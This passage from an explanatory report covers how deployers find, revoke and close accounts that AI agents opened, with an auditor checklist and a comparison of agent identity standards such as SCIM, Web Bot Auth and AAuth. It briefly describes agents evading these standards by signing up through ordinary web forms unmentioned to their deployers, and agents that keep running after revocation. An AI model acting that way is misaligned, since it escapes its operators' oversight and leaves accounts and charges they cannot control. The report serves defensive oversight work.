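**Lost login.** *A Transcontinental Analysis of Account Remediation Protocols of Popular Websites* (2023) found that most of the sites it examined gave no clear steps for restoring an account, which left the email account as the only way back in. Without access to that email account, the deployer may still be able to disable the credentials. GitHub's *Revocation* describes a way to do this without logging in, even for tokens from an old account the user can't reach. Anyone can submit up to 1,000 tokens at a time. GitHub (2026) extended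 this in March from personal access tokens to tokens issued to apps, including some refresh tokens.

To revoke a token this way, the deployer must still have the token itself, and it can't undo the revocation. This method doesn't work for passwords, and it leaves the account open. Notice of the revocation goes to the owner's main email address (GitHub, 2025), so a deployer that has lost access to that mailbox won't see it.

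**Unresponsive service.** About a fifth of websites in the 2023 study gave no information on how to delete an account. The deployer can write to the support address and, if no one replies, to the service's security or privacy contact. Meanwhile, it can revoke any access it can, remove the content and block the card. It should record the dates of its messages and check again at the next billing date.

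**Published packages and projects.** Deleting these can create a new danger. RubyGems (2026) explains that nobody can reuse the number of a withdrawn version, but a package's name can be reclaimed once all its versions are gone. A stranger who took the name could publish a higher version, and programs that install the latest release would fetch it.

GitHub permanently retires some project names when an account closes, for example if people made more than 100 copies of the project in the previous week. If a less-used project's name is not retired, a stranger could register the old username after 90 days, recreate the project and supply different code to anyone still using the address. It is safer to keep such an account, remove its keys and leave a notice saying where the project has moved. If a package is harmful, the deployer should ask the registry to withdraw it and block the name.

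Some accounts are worth keeping, for example because someone may want the rainfall data next year or an injured party may want the record kept. A named person should take over each of these accounts, with a new password, contact address, second login check and payment card. That person revokes every credential the agent had and issues new ones only if they're needed. Where the service bars transfers, the organisation stays the holder and the named person only manages the account. The register should list the new owner's name, the reason for keeping the account and a date for reviewing it.

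### A checklist for an auditor

An auditor should ask for evidence on each point, because a deployer can easily write that it closed an account, and the claim is hard to check.

| Question | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Has the agent stopped, along with any agents or programs it started? | An egress log with no later connections, and a list of triggers and schedules, all off |
| Did the deployer save evidence before changing anything? | Copies dated before the first revocation, with matching hashes, or a written reason for the exception |
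| Has it revoked every credential? | One list drawn from the vault, the transcript and the service's settings page, with a revocation time for each entry |
| Has hosted work ended? | The service's pages for jobs, schedules and webhooks, saved after the shutdown |
| Has billing ended? | The cancellation message, and a full billing period without a new charge |
| Where did the content go? | A list of what the deployer deleted, and who received the rest |
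| Did the service confirm the closure? | A message that identifies the account |
| Do the old credentials fail? | Refused requests over at least 30 minutes |
| Can the deployer still receive mail for the account? | A test message, the name of the person who reads the mailbox, and its retirement date |

Zhu and Wang's method for judging whether an agent's authority has really ended has three possible results, which also suit accounts. An account is closed if the evidence covers every question, and it is not closed if anything still works, such as a key that returns data. If evidence is missing, the result is "cannot be shown", however much time has passed. The auditor should therefore expect the deployer to list an account as "cannot be shown" if the service never replies and offers no way to check its keys. Accounts the deployer has deliberately kept need a separate list, with the owner and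 review date for each.

The auditor should also repeat the credential test on a few accounts and search one mailbox or egress log for accounts missing from the register, since the checklist can't detect those.

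## Agent identity standards that would help a deployer list and revoke accounts

A deployer could skip much of this searching and testing if services gave it a list of its agents' accounts and shut them all on one instruction. Several groups are writing standards that could make part of this possible. A useful standard would also let a service see that a visitor is an agent and whose it is.

Most of these standards are still Internet-Drafts, working documents that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards. A draft expires after six months unless its authors replace it, and many never become standards.

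### SCIM, extended from staff to agents

A company's identity provider, the system that manages staff logins, can create a new employee's accounts at outside services and remove them when the employee leaves. It usually does this through SCIM (System for Cross-domain Identity Management). *AI Agent Resource Extension for the System for Cross-domain Identity Management (SCIM)* (Wahl, Zollner and colleagues, 2026) proposes a SCIM record for agents, similar to the one for staff.

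The identity provider would send the service a unique name for the agent, a display name, a field that marks it as active or inactive, and a list of owners. An owner can be any person, group or other agent that the service already has a record of. But the list is optional, and the sample record in the draft has no owner.

A deployer could use SCIM to request agent records from each connected service, but the records would cover only agents that the identity provider had registered there. If the rainfall agent signed up with the weather vendor by itself, its account would be missing. The IETF's *SCIM Agentic Schema Draft Consolidation Progress* (2026), a set of slides from a March meeting, includes listing and removing agents among the aims of the work. It describes creating an agent through an approval process that can't happen in real time, whereas an agent that reaches a sign-up form halfway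 through a task would open its account right then.

Revoking an agent's access is less certain. The identity provider can set the agent to inactive, but the draft lets each service decide what "inactive" means. One service might end all of the agent's sessions, while another might only hide the agent from a menu.

Kushwaha (2026), of Oracle, tries to fix this in *SCIM Agent Governance Extension*, an optional addition with more precise states. A suspended agent can return to work. A quarantined agent is under investigation, so the service must block all its access and keep its record unchanged. An archived agent cannot be restored. Quarantine would suit a complaint like Scott Shambaugh's, where the deployer has to stop the agent without destroying evidence.

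Kushwaha's extension also gives each agent an end date, after which the service should treat the agent as suspended and refuse it new credentials. The deployer can search for agents still marked active after their end date.

When a service quarantines or archives an agent, it must revoke the agent's tokens and sessions. Quarantine also blocks all other access, which would include access through an API key. The rule doesn't cover hosted jobs or paid plans.

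The draft by Wahl and colleagues replaces two rival proposals, including Abbey and Cohen (2025), *SCIM Agents and Agentic Applications Extension*, which lapsed in April. No IETF working group has adopted the Wahl draft yet, and it expires on 7 December 2026 unless it is renewed. Kushwaha's draft expires on 27 January 2027.

### Shared revocation signals

Kushwaha considers SCIM too slow for emergencies because services may not receive a change until the next routine update. The extension therefore recommends also sending an alert through the Shared Signals Framework, a set of standards from the OpenID Foundation.

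The identity provider and the service first agree on a channel. When an account is disabled, a session is revoked, or something else changes, the identity provider sends a short signed message that names the event and the user or agent concerned. The service checks the signature and decides what to do. Under auth.md, an agent provider can send a signed notice that serves a similar purpose for accounts opened with an ID-JAG.

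This is the most mature part of the system. The OpenID Foundation approved final versions of the framework in September 2025. The IETF has also approved a specification for sending SCIM changes in the same message format, according to its *Protocol Action* notice. *AUTH48* (Cam-Winget, 2026), a message from the editing process, shows that the specification was in final editing in May 2026 as the future RFC 9967.

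Shared signals help only when both sides already use the same identifier for the agent. They can't identify an unknown visitor or produce a list of accounts.

### Following one stop order

Suppose the weather vendor had adopted SCIM for agents, Kushwaha's states and shared signals, and the deployer's identity provider had registered research agent 3 there. J. Marsh learns that the agent's login has leaked and wants it shut out:

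1. An administrator marks the agent as quarantined in the identity provider.
2. The identity provider sends the change to the vendor through SCIM, along with a signed alert.
3. The vendor checks the signature and finds its own record of the agent.
4. The vendor blocks access, revokes tokens and sessions, and preserves the record.
5. The deployer asks the vendor for the agent's current state and tests an old credential.
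6. J. Marsh cancels the trial, saves the contents and closes the account.

J. Marsh has to do the last step by hand, because none of these standards cancels a plan or closes an account. If Marsh skips it, the trial will still become a paid plan on 16 December.

The order can stop earlier if the vendor has adopted less, or if the agent opened the account another way.

| Situation at the vendor | Where the order stops | What keeps working |
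|---|---|---|
| Neither SCIM for agents nor shared signals | At the identity provider, which has nowhere to send it | Every credential, job and paid plan |
| SCIM for agents, but no shared signals | It waits for the next SCIM update | Everything until then |
| Both, but the agent signed up through the web form | At step 3, because the vendor knows only customer number 88135 and cannot match it to research agent 3 | Every credential, job and paid plan |
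| Both, but without Kushwaha's states, and the vendor's "inactive" blocks only logins | At step 4 | The API key, hosted jobs and paid plan |

In all these situations the identity provider could still show the agent as quarantined, because that status is the provider's own record. Even an acknowledgement from the vendor confirms only that a valid message arrived. The deployer therefore still has to test whether the old credentials work.

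### Signed web requests

Web Bot Auth lets a website recognise automated visitors. The agent's operator publishes public keys at a web address, and the agent signs its requests with the matching private key. Each request includes that address, so the website can fetch the public key and check the signature.

*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, of Cloudflare and Google, 2026) sets out rules for signing agents' web requests. An IETF working group has adopted the draft, and the version of 1 September 2026 expires on 5 March 2027. Each agent is identified by a web address. A valid signature proves that someone with a key published at that address signed the request, but not who operates the agent or whether it has permission to act.

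If the address is on the deployer's own domain, a service can reasonably infer whose agent it is. Agents that run on another company's product usually carry that company's address instead. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, the browser signs its requests as chatgpt.com, so the weather vendor could tell that ChatGPT had visited but not which customer sent it. OpenAI also says that this browser can't sign in to websites or make payments at launch, so for now its signatures will rarely lead to an account.

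Signatures could help with rented browsers, which hide sign-up pages from the deployer's egress log. Meunier and Major give an example in which the agent and the browser company each sign the same request, so the service can record both addresses. The second signature shows that the browser forwarded a request signed by the agent, but not that the agent's owner authorised the browser.

Web Bot Auth has no command for listing accounts. But services can group their logs by address, so a deployer could ask a service which sign-ups came from the deployer's agents. This works only if the service kept the address with the account record and is willing to search for it.

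The basic signature is also weak evidence of a sign-up, because it may cover only the name of the website and the agent's address, not the contents of the form. Anyone who intercepts the signature can reuse it on that website until it expires, and the draft recommends that it expire within 24 hours. To prove what it submitted, an agent should also sign the page address, the type of request and a hash of the form's contents.

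Web Bot Auth has no revocation mechanism. A deployer can remove a key from its published list, but services accept the key until their saved copies of the list expire, which takes a day in the draft's example. Even then, an API key issued at sign-up would normally still work in unsigned requests. Removing the signing key therefore leaves the agent's accounts open and makes the agent harder to recognise.

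Adoption is further along than for the other agent-specific proposals. AWS (2025) added support to its web firewall that November, and Akamai, which delivers and protects websites, lets customers allow, delay or block verified agents. Cloudflare, Vercel and the security company HUMAN also check OpenAI's signatures.

### AAuth and the Agent Auth Protocol

Dick Hardt, who edited the OAuth 2.0 standard, published AAuth in January 2026 as *Agent Auth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026) and later renamed it. A separate project, also called Agent Auth Protocol, comes from the makers of Better Auth, an open-source login library.

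AAuth replaces long-lived keys with short-lived passes tied to an agent's private key, so a copied pass is useless without the key. In the April version, Hardt (2026), *AAuth Protocol*, access to a service works like this:

1. An agent server, run by the agent's vendor or the deployer, gives the agent a name in the form of an email address and a token that should last no more than 24 hours.
2. The agent asks the service for access. The service returns a request that names the agent, is valid once and should expire within five minutes.
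3. The agent takes the request to its auth server, which knows which person or organisation the agent belongs to. The auth server may ask that person for approval.
4. The auth server issues a pass for that one service. The pass should last no more than an hour and must never last more than 24.

The service can therefore identify the agent and confirm that an auth server vouches for it. It may not receive the user's identity, because a pass may contain nothing but a list of permissions. *AAuth Bootstrap* (Hardt, 2026) describes how the user and the agent are first linked. A "person server" chosen by the user confirms who the user is, and the agent's vendor then issues the agent's name.

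AAuth comes closest to giving a deployer the list it needs. Each agent requests all its passes from a single auth server, which deals with the service's auth server if the service uses a different one. A deployer that controls its agents' auth server could use its records to see which services they had asked to use. It could also shut out all its agents by refusing new passes and letting the old ones expire, normally within an hour, but the accounts, their contents and any paid plans would remain.

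Newer versions of AAuth let a person approve a "mission", a description of the task that the agent attaches to its requests. A deployer could use missions to sort accounts by task, as it can by using a separate email address for each task. A critical blog post, *AAuth now has a mission layer*, argues that revoking a mission cannot guarantee that a running agent stops, partly because the agent's existing tokens may still be valid. It adds that different systems may interpret the same mission differently.

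AAuth is still changing quickly. Hardt posted three revisions between 15 and 17 June, and another version, the IETF's *AAuth-Protocol* (2026), is dated August. Any service that adopts AAuth now may have to rebuild its software.

Better Auth's protocol registers each running agent separately at a service, so the service can cut off one agent without affecting the user's other access. The design has no central list across services, so the deployer would have to look up and revoke registrations at each one. South warned in 2025 that competing identity systems would force developers to build the same connection repeatedly and would create several security models with different weaknesses. Two projects with almost the same name but different designs are an early sign of this.

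### Identifiers, registries and NIST

An identifier is more useful when it leads to someone who can answer a complaint. The IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (June 2026) proposes extending Web Bot Auth with a file that describes the agent, its purpose and its keys. The file borrows fields from OAuth, including one for contact details. If the agents had signed their requests and had such cards, RubyGems could have written to someone about the accounts it was blocking. The proposal doesn't include a list of accounts or a way to close them.

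*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that technical identity isn't enough, because current protocols can show that an agent exists and has technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. The paper proposes registering each AI system as a legal object tied to at least one identified person or company, with rules that software checks while the agent runs. The design includes a "legal kill switch" that withdraws the agent's authority. The paper lists testing the design in practice as an open question.

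NIST, the US standards institute, launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to support industry standards, open protocols and research on agent security and identity. That month, NIST's cybersecurity centre also asked for comments on a possible project about agent identity and authorisation. A deployer can't use the initiative to list or shut accounts because it isn't a protocol, but it could influence which protocols government agencies and large companies ask their suppliers to support.

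### The standards compared

| Standard | Can the service tell that a visitor is an agent, and whose? | Can the deployer get a list of accounts? | Can one action shut them all? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCIM for agents | Yes, if the owner field is filled in | Only those the identity provider created | It can block access at connected services, depending on what "inactive" means there | Individual drafts |
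| Shared signals | No | No | It carries the order quickly, but the service decides what to do | Final standards |
| Web Bot Auth | An agent, yes; its owner, only if the address is the deployer's | Only if the service searches its records | No | Working-group draft, already in use |
| AAuth | Yes, though perhaps not the user | From the auth server's records | It ends access, usually within an hour, at services that use AAuth | Individual draft, changing quickly |
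| Agent Auth Protocol | Yes, for agents that register | One service at a time | One service at a time | Draft from one open-source project |
| Signature Agent Card | An agent and a contact, if it provides one | No | No | Individual draft |
| NIST initiative | No | No | No | Programme of research and coordination |

None of these standards closes an account, and most of the help they offer depends on the service adopting them. AAuth would give a deployer the most control, but it is unfinished. Web Bot Auth is already in use but gives the deployer no way to revoke access. SCIM and shared signals would work well together for services that a company has chosen in advance, but they would not cover the unplanned sign-ups that are hardest to find.

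### Agents that sign up through an ordinary form

An agent that opens a browser and fills in a form can avoid all these standards. South also says that browser agents bypass the controls that services build into their APIs. Meunier and Major accept that an agent can abandon one web address and set up another, because their protocol is meant for honest clients that want services to recognise them.

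A deployer can partly solve this itself. If it already sends its agents' web traffic through a proxy, the proxy can sign every request, including a sign-up form that an agent submits without mentioning it. The agent can't remove the signature, because the proxy adds it after the agent sends the request. This works only if the deployer blocks other routes to the internet and the service records the signature.

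Blycha and colleagues suggest a stricter remedy, in which organisations admit only registered agents. A company can enforce this on its own systems, as can a service on an API that requires a key. Enforcing it on a public sign-up page is much harder, because the service must first know which visitors are agents. Meunier and Major warn that a missing signature isn't evidence of anything, since most web requests, including those from people, are unsigned.

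A service could instead limit every new account until a known person or registered agent vouches for it. At RubyGems, this might have let newcomers download packages but not publish them, which would have slowed the flood in May. Human programmers would also have needed to be vouched for, and an agent could still avoid the limit by using a person's existing login.

### Lasting identifiers and tracking

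An identifier that helps a deployer find an account months later also helps services track the agent. If a person's agent always signs with the same personal web address, every site it visits could recognise that person. Services could compare their records, and a company that checks signatures for many sites could see much of the agent's activity on its own.

Meunier and Major recommend that keys identify a role or company rather than a person, and that operators avoid long-lived identifiers where possible. Changing keys gives little protection if the web address stays the same, because the address is the identifier. An address shared by many users, such as chatgpt.com, protects them much better, but the service then can't tell whose agent it is.

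A deployer could use a different web address for each service and record in its account register which address belongs to which service. Services would then find it harder to match their records, though addresses on the same domain would still identify the deployer. SCIM raises less concern, because the identity provider sends a record only to services the organisation has chosen to connect.

### Large platforms as gatekeepers

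Many websites leave decisions about automated visitors to a few large companies. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* describes a category called signed agents, which must have valid signatures and comply with Cloudflare's own policy. AWS says its firewall automatically allows verified agents. If websites keep these default settings, these companies could decide which agents can use much of the web.

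The protocol lets any deployer publish keys on its own domain without a gatekeeper's approval, and any service can check them without joining a programme or contacting the deployer first. That is a good answer to the charge that large companies control the standard, but a weaker one to the worry about default settings, because a site that accepts only agents on Cloudflare's list may still block a small deployer with a valid signature.

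Websites can reduce this dependence by setting their own rules, as Akamai allows, and by accepting valid signatures from unfamiliar addresses for low-risk requests. Blycha and colleagues propose an independent legal registry, with a role for government. The registry would take the decision away from private companies but would be another gatekeeper, and they list its governance as an open question.
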